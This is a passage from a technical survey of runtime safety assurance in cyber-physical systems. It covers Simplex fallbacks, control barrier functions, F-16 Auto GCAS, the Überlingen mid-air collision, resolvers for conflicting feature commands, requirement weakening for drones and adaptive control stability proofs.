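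The fallback also needs a safe state to end in. Hobbs and colleagues give the examples of a car at rest, an aeroplane flying in circles and a spacecraft in a safe orbit. The water main in the house with the leak controller has no such state. Closing the valve is safe during a leak but dangerous during a fire, and the reverse is true of opening it, so the fallback would have to detect which emergency was happening.

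### Correcting a command instead of replacing the controller

Full braking is a harsh response if easing off the accelerator would do. Some designs therefore leave the main controller in charge and change its commands only as much as safety requires. To compare them, let h be the car's spare distance, where d is the gap to the obstacle and v is the speed:

h = d − 0.5v − v²/10

The car is in the safe set when h is at least zero.

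A shield checks each action that a controller might take and blocks any that would lead out of the safe set. Researchers often use shields with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error and would otherwise have to learn about crashes by crashing. In this example the shield enforces:

h(next state) ≥ 0

Say the car is 52.5 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s, and the shield checks one 0.1-second step ahead. Coasting would leave 50.5 metres, and the car needs 50 to stop, so the shield allows it. Accelerating at 2 m/s² would leave 50.49 metres, but the car would be slightly faster and need 50.9 to stop, so the shield blocks it.

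A control barrier function limits how fast the spare distance may shrink. The function is h itself, and the simplest form of the inequality is:

dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

The designer chooses α, a positive number. The inequality allows h to fall quickly when h is large, but not at all when h reaches zero. At each step, the filter selects from the commands that satisfy the inequality the one closest to the command the main controller proposed.

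For the car, dh/dt is −v − (0.5 + v/5)a, where a is the acceleration. At 20 m/s with α set to 0.5, the rule becomes a ≤ (0.5h − 20)/4.5. The car may accelerate at up to 1.1 m/s² when the obstacle is 100 metres away. At 90 metres it may no longer accelerate, and if it is still travelling at 20 m/s at 70 metres, it must brake at 2.2 m/s² or more.

A car whose main controller is set to hold 20 m/s would start slowing at 90 metres and never need to brake harder than about 3.1 m/s². The weakened brakes could deliver that, but only by luck. If the obstacle first appeared at 50 metres, the filter would command 4.4 m/s², more than the brakes could deliver.

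Jäger and colleagues describe several practical problems with these filters. Finding a valid barrier function for a complicated machine is still an open problem, and the calculation may finish late or find no permitted command. Small fluctuations near the edge of the safe set can also turn the correction on and off rapidly, wearing out the machinery. Hobbs and colleagues attribute this chatter mainly to Simplex-style switching and present barrier functions as the smoother choice. Both methods can chatter, and which is worse probably depends on sensor noise and on how abruptly the designer lets the filter intervene. A Simplex system can reduce chatter by keeping the fallback in control until a separate release condition holds.

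A third approach blends the two controllers' commands and gives the fallback more weight as danger approaches. The blended command can be worse than either original. If one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, averaging their commands sends the vehicle straight into the tree.

### Evidence from fighter aircraft

The US Air Force has used an automatic fallback on F-16 fighters since 2014, with the pilot as the main controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g. If that path comes too close to the ground on a digital terrain map, the system performs the manoeuvre. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

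In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. It also attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying working aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of those. The individual saves are better evidence than the 98% estimate, which comes from the Air Force laboratory that developed the system. An unconscious pilot in a steep dive would very probably have died without it. The F-35 received the technology in 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy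 Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will install it on two more types of jet.

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speeds, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. Pilots can also turn it off, and one told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so. The designers therefore made it act very late. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

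A crash in South Korea on 6 May 2023 exposed another limit. According to the *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*, an F-16 partly lost electrical power about 11 seconds after take-off, while in cloud. At the same time, the aircraft reported a failure of its ground-collision system. The main horizon display began to give false readings without any failure warning and disagreed with the standby display. The pilot became disoriented, descended too low to recover and ejected 710 feet above the ground.

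The same fault created the danger and removed the protection against it. Designing the system to switch off was probably still right. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a system with bad navigation data could roll the aircraft upside down and "pull up" into the ground. A better defence would be an independent source of power and attitude data.

### When protectors interfere with each other

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev 154 carrying mostly Russian schoolchildren and a DHL Boeing 757 carrying cargo were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller in Zurich and TCAS, a collision-avoidance device on each aircraft, should have kept them apart. When two TCAS units detect a likely collision, they exchange signals and advise one crew to climb and the other to descend.

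The controller was working two stations alone while a colleague rested. Because of maintenance, the radar system was in a reduced mode without its usual visual collision warning, and the main telephone system was off. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and repeatedly tried to phone Zurich, but could not get through.

Forty-three seconds before the collision, the Zurich controller noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the same crew received a TCAS instruction to climb, and the Boeing's crew received one to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed. The Tupolev's crew discussed the contradiction, but continued down after the controller repeated the instruction to descend. The Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent by radio, but the controller, who was also handling another aircraft, missed the message. The two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and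 all 71 people on board died.

Either protection would probably have worked alone. If both crews had followed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed and the other descended. Without TCAS, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. But TCAS did not send its advice to the controller and could not take the controller's instruction into account.

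German investigators found that the rules on which instruction to follow were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operating manual described air traffic control as the most important safeguard and TCAS as an additional aid. The same kind of conflict had nearly caused a collision between two airliners over Japan in January 2001. After Überlingen, the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization stated explicitly that pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller contradicts it. A later version of TCAS is also better at detecting when the aircraft are both climbing or both descending, and at reversing its advice.

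Protectors can also interfere when they only restart. *Orthogonal Fault Tolerance for Dynamically Adaptive Systems* (Khan, 2014) describes a house with a feature that lights rooms when people are present. The owner adds a second feature that deters burglars by switching lights on and off when the house is empty. A light controller runs the lamps, and a home controller tracks whether anyone is in. Each controller has a recovery mechanism that saves its state and restores the last saved state after a failure.

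Suppose the family leaves. The home controller records that the house is empty, and the light controller changes to the burglar-deterring pattern. Then the light controller fails and recovers an earlier state, in which it lights only occupied rooms. The house stays dark although the home controller is working correctly. In the opposite mismatch, lights can switch on and off to deter burglars while people are home. Each controller's recovery mechanism restores a state that was once valid for that controller, but the two states no longer match.

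Khan proposes modelling the recovery mechanisms separately and using a model checker to look for such mismatches before adding a feature to the running system. The paper illustrates the method but leaves a realistic trial to future work. Restoring both controllers together would also prevent the mismatch, but then a failure in one would interrupt the other.

Aircraft designers face a similar choice when they combine protections against hitting the ground, hitting other aircraft and entering forbidden airspace. An integrated system can choose a manoeuvre that avoids all three, but it costs much more and takes longer to build. Separate protections are easier to verify and replace, and a switch can deal with the most urgent danger first. Hobbs and colleagues point out that an aircraft might then avoid the ground by flying into forbidden airspace. That is usually better than hitting the ground,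 but someone has to set that priority beforehand.

### Whether protection adds more risk than it removes

Like a monitor, a protective layer is itself a component, so it adds possible interactions. Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime protection raises costs, adds parts that can fail and gives attackers more to attack. They advise against it where a simple controller would meet the requirements or where engineers can verify the main controller exhaustively. The Überlingen collision strongly supports this objection, and automated repairs have also caused outages.

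But most possible interactions are harmless, so it is better to compare accident rates:

accident rate with the layer = λ(1 − c) + m

Here λ is the accident rate without the layer, c is the share of those accidents the layer prevents, and m is the rate of accidents it causes. The layer lowers the total risk if m is less than cλ. Suppose a fleet has 10 accidents per million hours, and a new layer prevents 80% of them but causes 1. The total falls from 10 to 3, even though the system has become more complicated.

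Designers can keep m low by making the layer small and limiting when it acts. *Certified Control* (2021) describes a simple safety controller as a small trusted base, meaning that safety depends on that controller and its switch, and much less on the complicated software they oversee. The long list of times when Auto GCAS must not act has the same purpose, but it includes only interactions that somebody foresaw.

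Keeping c high requires the fallback controller and the decision module to be independent of faults in the main system. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the Simplex guarantee fails if a fault in a shared operating system crashes either one. *S3A* (2012) describes a version that runs both of them on a separate chip, so a crash of the main computer would not stop them. In South Korea, separate chips would not have been enough if they had shared the power supply that failed.

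The objection is right about layers that share equipment with the main system or can contradict another layer's orders. It is much weaker against a small, independent layer that rarely acts and has clear priority when it does. Leaving out such a layer would also mean relying on exhaustive analysis at the design stage, which Sifakis and Harel (2023), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, consider unrealistic for autonomous systems.

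### Protecting several agents at once

A rule that is safe for one vehicle can be unsafe when two vehicles use it. If two of the cars from the braking example drive towards each other at 20 m/s, each may follow the rule "brake when the obstacle is 50 metres away". That rule assumes a stationary obstacle. Here both cars are moving and each needs 50 metres to stop, so they need 100 metres between them. If both switch to braking when they are 50 metres apart, each is still travelling at almost 16 m/s when they collide.

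The cars therefore need a safe set that covers both of them. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) combines Simplex with assume/guarantee contracts, so that protecting each component's contract also protects properties of the whole system. Each car's contract could guarantee full braking once the gap shrinks to 100 metres, assuming the other car does the same.

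Proving a joint fallback safe in advance may be too hard when there are many vehicles. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace that proof with runtime checks in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. In designs of this kind, the fallback proposes a complete plan, and the decision module checks that it leads to a safe state. If a new plan fails the check, the system carries out the last one that passed. Mehmood and colleagues proved their architecture safe and used it in two case studies, on coordinating several robots and on groups of F-16s. Neural networks controlled the F-16s and sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the architecture still prevented collisions.

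Barrier functions already protect groups of real robots at the Robotarium, a laboratory where people control a swarm by submitting code over the internet. The operators can't check every program, so the barrier functions correct any command that would make robots collide, whatever program it came from. This is close to the ideal case for runtime protection because the robots are small, their movements are easy to model, cameras track them, and one operator controls the whole arena.

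On open roads and in shared airspace, no single operator controls all the agents, and a joint guarantee covers only those that take part. At Überlingen, the two TCAS units had coordinated their advice correctly, but the air traffic controller was not part of that exchange.

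## Resolving conflicting commands as they arise

At Überlingen, the Tupolev's crew had to choose between two conflicting instructions. Software features create the same problem when they send incompatible commands to one actuator, a part such as a throttle, brake or valve that turns commands into physical action. For example, a car may have cruise control set to 60 km/h when its speed limiter detects a 40 km/h limit. Cruise control then commands more acceleration while the speed limiter commands less. A resolver is a program that determines what the car should do, often within a fraction of a second.

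### Detecting a conflict without a list

Bocovich and Atlee (2014), in *Variable-Specific Resolutions for Feature Interactions*, define a conflict as a set of commands that a system cannot carry out in the same step, such as two different values for one variable. In their design, the system repeats three steps:

1. Every feature reads the sensors and issues its commands, without any information about the other features.
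2. The system groups the commands by the variable they would set, such as acceleration or steering angle.
3. A separate resolver for each variable turns its group of commands into one value, or into a sequence of values.

If only one feature has sent a command, the resolver passes it on unchanged. The designer has to know which variable each command sets, but not which features the car will have. This method covers all 276 pairs that 24 features can form, as well as any pair that includes a feature the owner downloads later.

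Grouping commands by variable would miss the conflict between the fire and leak controllers in the house, because they operate different valves. Raghavan, Watanabe and colleagues therefore also compare commands to different variables that affect the same measured quantity (*Property-Driven Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions*, 2018). If the designer's model recorded that both valves affect the pressure in the sprinkler pipe, such a detector could pair the two commands, even if the designer had not foreseen a fire.

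Timing causes further misses. The fire controller opens its valve well before the leak controller closes the main, so the detector would also have to track earlier commands still in force. Bocovich and Atlee describe a related problem with anti-lock brakes and cruise control, which may run at different speeds. Their commands can alternate instead of coinciding, and the car shudders as its acceleration switches back and forth. A resolver with a short memory of its recent decisions might prevent this, but they left that for later work.

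### Fixed priorities and rules for each variable

When commands conflict, the simplest resolver carries out the one from the feature that ranks highest in a fixed order. It needs no predictions and takes almost no time. For example, pilots must follow TCAS when it conflicts with an air traffic controller's instructions.

The designer has to rank every new feature, though, and carmakers now add features by wireless update long after a car leaves the factory. Ranking n features can involve up to n! possible orders, or about 6 × 10²³ for 24 features. Designers reduce the work by ranking broad categories, such as safety features above comfort features. The system still rejects the lower-ranked feature's command entirely, even when a small compromise would have been enough.

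Another approach gives each variable its own rule for combining commands. Bocovich and Atlee examined 24 car features and found that they set only eight variables, six of which more than one feature could change. They therefore needed only six rules:

| Variable | Rule when commands differ |
|---|---|
| Acceleration | The driver comes first, then safety features, then the rest. Within a group, the lowest value wins. |
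| Steering | The driver comes first. Otherwise, average the commands. |
| Brake pressure | Safety features come first, then the driver, then the rest. The highest value wins, but if the car is swaying, average the safety commands. |
| Warning light | Show every requested value in turn, strongest first. |
| Warning chime | Play the most urgent sound. |
| Cabin air flow | Air quality comes before temperature. Within a group, the highest value wins. |

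Bocovich and Atlee proved that these resolvers never output conflicting values for the same variable. Their case study tested whether their notation could express sensible rules, but they did not simulate how a car would drive under those rules.

Rules for different variables can still contradict each other. If the driver presses the accelerator while a stability feature applies the brakes, the acceleration rule favours the driver and the brake rule favours the stability feature, so the car receives commands to speed up and brake at once. Bocovich and Atlee recognised that brake pressure affects acceleration, but did not deal with such links. Zibaeenejad, Zhang and Atlee (2017), in *Continuous Variable-Specific Resolutions of Feature Interactions*, extended the approach to linked variables and reported smooth results for three variables in a case study.

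Averaging has its own weakness, which is that it can dilute an urgent command. If one feature commands 9 degrees of steering to avoid an obstacle and two others command none, the car turns by 3 degrees. Each additional feature that commands a straight course reduces the turn further, even though the obstacle has not changed.

### Choosing the command with the best predicted outcome

A rule that treats the lowest acceleration as the safest can fail when the danger comes from behind. Raghavan and colleagues replace such rules with a property that the whole system should satisfy and a model that predicts what each command would do. Their resolver simulates the next few seconds under each competing command, calculates the property's robustness value for each simulation, and selects the command with the highest value.

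In one example, a car travelling at 60 km/h is 12 metres behind another travelling at 50 km/h, so they would collide in about 4.3 seconds. The property requires that whenever the time to collision is 5 seconds or less, it rises above 5 seconds within three further steps, which last one second each in this example. Cruise control commands an acceleration of 0.1 m/s², and the speed limiter commands −0.45 m/s².

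| Command | Predicted time to collision after 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s² | 3.19, 2.10, 1.05, 0.03 | 3.19 − 5 = −1.81 |
| −0.45 m/s² | 4.06, 3.91, 3.99, 4.59 | 4.59 − 5 = −0.41 |

Neither command restores the 5-second margin in time, but slowing down comes closer, so the resolver chooses the speed limiter.

Raghavan and colleagues compared this property-based resolver with the fixed lowest-acceleration rule in simulations of three cars in one lane. In one simulation, a fast car approached from behind. Under the fixed rule, the middle car stayed at its speed limit and the fast car hit it after about 45 seconds. The resolver alternated between commands to speed up and slow down until all three cars settled at similar speeds without crashing. In another simulation, the middle car was trapped between a slow car ahead and a fast one behind. The fixed rule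 led to a collision after 17.5 seconds. The resolver delayed the first impact until just after 20 seconds, but all three cars still crashed.

The resolver ran every tenth of a second and lengthened the simulations by 15% to 18%. Raghavan and colleagues assumed that the cars would report their speeds to one another, and that each feature would repeat the same command throughout the prediction. They thought the second assumption was necessary because outside suppliers write many of a car's features, and a carmaker cannot expect to have a predictive model of each one.

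The property in these tests covered only time to collision, so the resolver could break the speed limit to escape the fast car. Many drivers would do the same. But if the limit were set for a school crossing, the property would be a weak specification, and the resolver would still speed up.

### Searching for a command that no feature proposed

Sometimes all the conflicting commands are bad. One feature may steer a drone towards a wall to escape a pursuer, while another steers it away from the wall and into the pursuer's path. In *Synthesis-Based Resolution of Feature Interactions in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Gafford, Dürschmid and colleagues (2020) search for a new action that best satisfies the specification in the current conditions, such as flying along the wall. Their drone case study showed that this can produce an acceptable outcome even when none of the features' own commands would.

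Chu and colleagues point out that the method works only when the features issue the same type of command, such as two velocities. It cannot find a midpoint between landing and flying on. Negotiation is an older way to compromise. Griffeth and Velthuijsen proposed in 1994 that programs acting for the features exchange offers until they all accept one. Bocovich and Atlee object that many safety-critical systems cannot wait for several rounds of messages.

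### Overriding a component that defies the system's goal

A component can also conflict with the purpose of the system around it. *Cautious Adaptation of Defiant Components* (Maia, Vieira and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical drone carrying a kidney along the Thames from Guy's Hospital to St Thomas' Hospital in London. The drone's maker programmed it to land when its battery falls to 10%. This happens 2 km from St Thomas', though a favourable wind would let the drone finish the journey. The landing rule is sensible for ordinary flights, but here it could put the kidney in the river. Maia and colleagues call a component defiant if engineers cannot adapt it to meet both its own requirements and those of the larger system.

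They assume that nobody outside the manufacturer can see or change the drone's code, so they add a wrapper that intercepts the call to the landing routine. If the drone is over water, close to the hospital and in a strong wind, the wrapper lets it fly on. If it is over water but too far from the hospital, or the wind is not strong, the wrapper moves it over land first. In all other cases the drone should land as its maker intended.

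Engineers write the wrapper in advance and use a model checker to confirm three things:

- The original drone fails the system's goal in the exceptional situation.
- The wrapped drone meets that goal.
- In every other situation, the wrapped drone still meets its own requirements.

Maia and colleagues tried the approach on an organ-delivery application with drones and boats, which their industrial partners had conceived.

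These checks depend on an accurate description of the exception. In the example, flying on requires a favourable wind, but the written condition tests only for a strong one, so a strong headwind also satisfies it. A smaller error in the published code makes the rules for flying on and for moving aside both apply at exactly 2 km from the hospital in a strong wind. Maia and colleagues require an order of precedence among wrappers that respond to the same exception, which would settle the overlap.

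### Weakening the requirements until they fit together

Chu and colleagues borrowed the organ drone example to explain adaptive requirement weakening. In their version, turbulence drains the battery faster than expected, so a safe-landing feature commands the drone to land while a delivery planner commands it to keep flying. With fixed priorities, the drone must either abandon the delivery or ignore the battery. Under weakening, the resolver might lower the landing threshold from 10% to 5% for this flight. It might instead lower the threshold only to 8% and slow the drone to save power, so that the organ arrives a little later.

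The designer writes each feature's requirement in Signal Temporal Logic and sets bounds on how far the resolver may weaken it. The resolver can change three things:

- It can relax a value. With a bound of 3, "altitude above 5 metres" may become any limit down to "altitude above 2 metres".
- It can shorten the period over which something must always hold.
- It can lengthen the period within which something must eventually happen.

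The logic also has an "until" operator, for requirements such as "stay above 5 metres until you reach the landing pad". Chu and colleagues do not let the resolver change the operator's time limits. A later deadline makes it easier to reach the pad in time, but the drone may then have to stay above 5 metres for longer, so the new requirement might not be weaker overall.

They measure the degree of weakening, Δ, using robustness values:

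Δ = (value under the weakened requirement) − (value under the original requirement)

The drone that recorded altitudes of 6.0, 3.0 and 5.5 metres scored −2 against a 5-metre minimum over two seconds. If the resolver shortens the period to its first instant, the score rises to 1, so Δ is 3. Lowering the minimum to 2 metres gives the same score and Δ. The measure rates these changes equally, although the shorter period would let the drone fly into the ground a second later. A designer can prevent this by setting tight bounds on changes to time.

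To find out which weakened requirements are achievable, the resolver needs an environment model, which gives the next state for each current state and action. For the drone, the model includes its position, velocity and remaining battery, how fast the battery drains at different speeds, and the estimated position and speed of a nearby drone.

The resolver then solves an optimisation problem. It looks for amounts of weakening and a sequence of N actions that minimise

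Δ(landing) + Δ(delivery)

subject to these constraints:

- The recorded past matches what the sensors observed.
- Each future state follows from the one before it and the chosen action, according to the model.
- The whole flight, past and predicted, satisfies both weakened requirements.
- Every weakening stays within its bound.

If some sequence of actions satisfies both original requirements, the resolver weakens neither. This is useful because the detector flags any two features that act on the same part of the environment, including some pairs that can coexist.

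Chu and colleagues write the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, in which all relationships are linear and some unknowns must be whole numbers. The commercial solver Gurobi either returns a solution or reports that none exists, in which case the resolver carries out one of the two original commands.

### How weakening performed in simulated flights

Chu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone running PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot. In the delivery study, the drone had to begin landing when its battery fell below 40%. The resolver could lower this threshold to 20%, but it could not weaken the requirement to deliver the organ on time. In the surveillance study, another drone chased the first one, which had to stay more than 10 units from its pursuer. Whenever it came within 20 units of the map's edge, it also had to move back beyond 20 units almost at once. The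 resolver could reduce both distances to 2 units.

Chu and colleagues used 25 random scenarios in each study and ran each scenario four times. Two runs used weakening, each with a different feature as the fallback, and two used fixed priorities, each with a different feature ranked highest. They scored every run against the original requirements for as long as the conflict lasted.

Average satisfaction was higher with weakening than with the priority method in both studies. In the delivery study, both averages were negative because landing and continuing to fly are so different that choosing one severely violates the requirement for the other, but the violation was smaller with weakening. Weakening also kept satisfaction of the landing requirement above its permitted minimum even in the worst run, which the priority method did not. Neither method could guarantee on-time delivery.

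In the surveillance study, weakening did not guarantee the minimum requirements. The pursuer sometimes forced the drone into a position where it could not avoid hitting the boundary. No weakening within the bounds could help, so the resolver used its fallback command. The worst boundary score was −22.26 with weakening and −46.26 with priorities. If the scores are plain distances, the minimum requirement corresponds to −18, and the drone ended up about 2 units beyond the edge with weakening and about 26 with priorities. Chu and colleagues had expected weakening to guarantee the minimum requirements more strongly than priorities, but concluded that their results did not support this.

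The higher averages are less impressive than they look, because they measure almost the same thing that the resolver is built to maximise. A priority resolver is designed to ignore one of the two requirements, so it will usually score poorly on an average of both. The worst case matters more for safety, and in that case weakening reduced the violation but did not prevent it.

Looking further ahead might have helped, because the surveillance requirements covered only the next moment or two, and a drone could satisfy them while flying into a position it could not escape. The safe sets used in Simplex avoid this by excluding every state from which the fallback cannot recover. A verified fallback controller would also be a better last resort than one of the commands that caused the conflict, although a drone caught between a pursuer and a wall may have no such controller.

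Each resolution took about 0.28 seconds on average, and the autopilot updated its commands every 0.5 seconds, so the calculations did not noticeably disrupt the flights. The tests ran on a six-core computer with 32 gigabytes of memory. A drone's onboard computer working at half the speed would need about 0.56 seconds, more than the 0.5 seconds between updates. The average also gives little indication of how long the slowest calculation takes, and that calculation might come at the worst moment. Raghavan and colleagues used a rate of ten decisions a second for cars, and this solver would be almost three times too slow for that.

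### What the designer still has to predict

Maia and colleagues' wrappers require somebody to foresee each exceptional situation. Weakening can resolve conflicts that nobody foresaw, as long as the environment model covers the physical effects involved. The designer still has to predict how the environment responds to each action, but this is often easier than predicting every conflict between features. An error in the model can lead to a wrong resolution in any conflict that depends on the faulty part.

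Suppose the organ drone is 4 km from the hospital with 12% of its battery left. It must land when the battery falls to 10%, but the resolver can lower this threshold to as little as 5%. At the modelled rate of 1% per kilometre, the drone would arrive with 8%, so the resolver lowers the threshold to 8% and the drone flies on. If turbulence raises the real rate to 2.5% per kilometre, the battery falls to 7% after 2 km, and the predicted charge on arrival falls to 5%. Any further flight at the real rate would take the prediction below the 5% limit, leaving the resolver without a solution. The drone then has to land with 7% left, perhaps over the river. If the threshold had stayed at 10%, the drone would have started to land after 0.8 km.

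In this example, new battery readings limited the damage by making the prediction more pessimistic with every cycle. They did not correct the assumed rate of 1% per kilometre, so the drone used up part of its safety margin before the resolver ran out of options. Chu and colleagues suggest that probabilistic models would be more realistic, but these would need a very different method of weakening. An effect missing from the model, such as the drain from a new camera on the same battery, would cause the same kind of error.

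### Requirements that cannot bend

Weakening suits requirements that are about equally important and can tolerate a temporary loss of performance. Chu and colleagues advise against it for functions such as emergency braking, where even a small loss may be unacceptable, and think a fixed priority may work better there. A designer could combine the two methods by forbidding any weakening of the braking requirement and making the braking command the fallback. The resolver would then look for a compromise among the other requirements, and if it found none, the car would still brake.

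Adding the weakenings can also give poor results when one requirement matters much more than another. Suppose plan A violates a collision margin by 0.1, while plan B keeps the margin but violates a comfort limit by 3. Plan A has the smaller sum, so it is chosen. A lexicographic method compares the plans on the collision margin first and considers comfort only if they tie, so it chooses plan B. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) applies this kind of ordering to motion planning. The designer again has to supply a ranking, but of requirements, which usually change less often than a car's features.

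### Conflicts among more than two features

Three features can conflict even when every pair is compatible. Suppose each needs 4 amps from a supply that provides 10. Any two can run together, but all three need 12. A resolver that checks one pair at a time would miss the conflict, while one that checks all three together could divide the necessary 2-amp cut among them.

The optimisation problem can include a third requirement in the same way as the other two. Chu and colleagues expect the method to work for any number of features, but they tested it only on pairs. Extra requirements make the calculation harder, and it already took more than half of the drone's control cycle. Rules for single variables handle many features more easily, since finding the lowest of ten commands takes hardly any longer than finding the lowest of two. But if the three features set three different variables, such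 rules would not detect that the features share a power supply.

### Recovery, faster solvers and devices that meet at runtime

A system is less safe than it needs to be if a requirement stays weak after the trouble has passed. *Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* (Chu, Koe and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats recovery as the reverse of weakening a requirement. In its example, an underwater vehicle inspecting a pipeline must dive and regain contact within 5 seconds if it loses sight of the pipe. In murky water, the system can extend the deadline to 15 seconds so the vehicle can descend more slowly. If a thruster fails, the system can halve the required thrust from 100 to 50 newtons.

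When conditions improve, the same calculation finds the strongest requirement that the vehicle can meet, so engineers do not have to write separate recovery rules. In a case study, this approach satisfied the requirements better than TOMASys, an earlier framework for adaptive systems, with reasonable computing overhead. The approach still relies on a model of the environment. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, a 2026 paper, presents a related idea in GR(1), a notation for what a system must keep achieving as long as its environment behaves as assumed.

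Other researchers are trying to speed up the calculation. Smith and Leahy (2026), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, plan robots' actions with solvers that combine logical and arithmetic reasoning. In their comparison with mixed-integer programming, these solvers performed best on tasks with long time horizons and adapted more quickly to changes in the environment. Weakening relies on a similar search for actions, so it might benefit too. A longer horizon could help a surveillance drone avoid being trapped, provided the model's predictions remain accurate that far ahead.

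*SafeOrchestrate* (2026) deals with devices from different makers that come together only at runtime. An operator states a goal in ordinary language, and the software works out how to coordinate the devices it finds, with safety checks before any physical action. Web standards already let a device publish a machine-readable description of its properties, actions and events, which could help a detector find commands that affect the same device. But if a valve's description lists only "open" and "close", it does not show which sprinklers the valve supplies. Someone would have to add that information, or the system would have to learn it from measurements.

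## Adaptive control when the coupling between components is unknown

Adaptive control is feedback control that adjusts its own parameters using measurements, without an exact model of what it controls, so it can be used when nobody has described how two devices affect each other. Even ordinary feedback can compensate for an effect it does not model. For example, a thermostat turns up the heating in a cold room whether someone has opened a window or the neighbours have switched off their radiators. But if the neighbours have a thermostat too, each one's corrections disturb the other, and together they can make matters worse.

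### When two coupled loops stay stable

The small-gain condition is a simple test for stability. A unit's gain is the largest factor by which it can amplify a disturbance. Two units that feed into each other stay stable if the product of their gains is below 1.

Say unit A has a gain of 0.8 and unit B a gain of 1.1. A disturbance of size 1 comes back round the loop at no more than 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88, then 0.77, and so on. In the worst case these all add up:

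1 + 0.88 + 0.88² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.88) ≈ 8.3

The pair is stable, but it may amplify a disturbance more than eightfold, which could still break something. If wear raises B's gain to 1.3, the product of the gains is 1.04 and the condition no longer guarantees stability. The pair might still be stable, because the condition doesn't account for the timing and direction of the returning effects, which may partly cancel the original disturbance.

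This test requires an upper limit on each gain, but no model of the units' internal workings. *Decentralized adaptation in interconnected uncertain systems with nonlinear parametrization* gives conditions of this sort on the subsystems' gains for groups of adaptive controllers. Some adaptive controllers work without even those limits, by responding more and more strongly until the disturbance dies away.

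### A controller that raises its own gain

Consider a chemical tank whose reaction speeds up as it gets hotter. Let x be the number of degrees above the target temperature and u the effect of the heating or cooling. The temperature changes at the rate

dx/dt = ax + u

The number a says how fast a deviation grows if nobody intervenes, and the designer doesn't know it. The controller applies u = −θx, where θ is the feedback gain, meaning the strength of the correction. Any θ above a would bring the tank back to its target. Since a is unknown, the controller starts low and increases θ for as long as there is a deviation:

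dθ/dt = γx²

The designer chooses γ, a positive number that sets the speed of adaptation.

The proof that this works uses a method named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov, which looks for an energy-like quantity that can only fall:

1. Pick any number k larger than a. It appears only in the proof.
2. Define V = x²/2 + (θ − k)²/(2γ), which is never negative.
3. Calculate how V changes. The first term contributes (a − θ)x² and the second (θ − k)x². The θs cancel, leaving dV/dt = (a − k)x².
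4. Since k is larger than a, V falls whenever x is not zero. Neither x nor θ can therefore grow without limit.
5. V can't fall below zero, so the total of x² over all time is finite. As x cannot jump, it must die away to zero, and θ levels off.

With a = 1, γ = 1, θ starting at zero and the tank 1 degree too hot, the deviation rises to 1.41 degrees and then falls to zero. The gain ends at 2.41, although any value above 1 would have been enough.

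Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace interest in adaptive control to 1950s autopilots, which had to work over a wide range of speeds and altitudes. An early method, the MIT rule, adjusted parameters in the direction that reduced the error, but it could make a system unstable if the adjustment lagged behind the measurement. Researchers then turned to Lyapunov's method because it builds the stability proof into the design.

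### Two controllers that exchange no messages

Now put two such tanks side by side, each with a = 1, so that each also warms by 0.5 degrees per minute for every degree its neighbour is too hot. Each has its own controller, which measures only its own tank:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + 0.5x₂ − θ₁x₁

dx₂/dt = x₂ + 0.5x₁ − θ₂x₂

Both gains grow by the same rule as before. Adding up the V of each tank gives

dV/dt = (1 − k)(x₁² + x₂²) + x₁x₂

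The last term comes from the coupling. It is never more than half of x₁² + x₂², so

dV/dt ≤ (1.5 − k)(x₁² + x₂²)

V therefore falls if k is above 1.5, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. The proof requires only that such a gain exists. Neither controller uses the value 1.5, and neither designer has to know that the other tank is there. In this sense, control can adjust for an interaction that nobody predicted.

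The small-gain condition gives the same threshold. If both feedback gains are fixed at k, a lasting deviation in one tank can cause a deviation up to 0.5/(k − 1) times as large in the other. This factor drops below 1 when k passes 1.5. If both tanks start 1 degree too hot, with the same settings as before, the gains end at 3.30. Each factor is then about 0.22, and their product is about 0.05.

Stronger coupling only raises the gain required. With a coupling of 5 instead of 0.5, the threshold is 6, and the same two controllers would still bring both tanks to their targets. But the temperatures would first climb to 6.1 degrees above target, compared with 1.8 for the weaker coupling. The proof guarantees where the system ends up but gives little information about its behavior on the way. A larger γ would reduce the peak but leave the gains higher.

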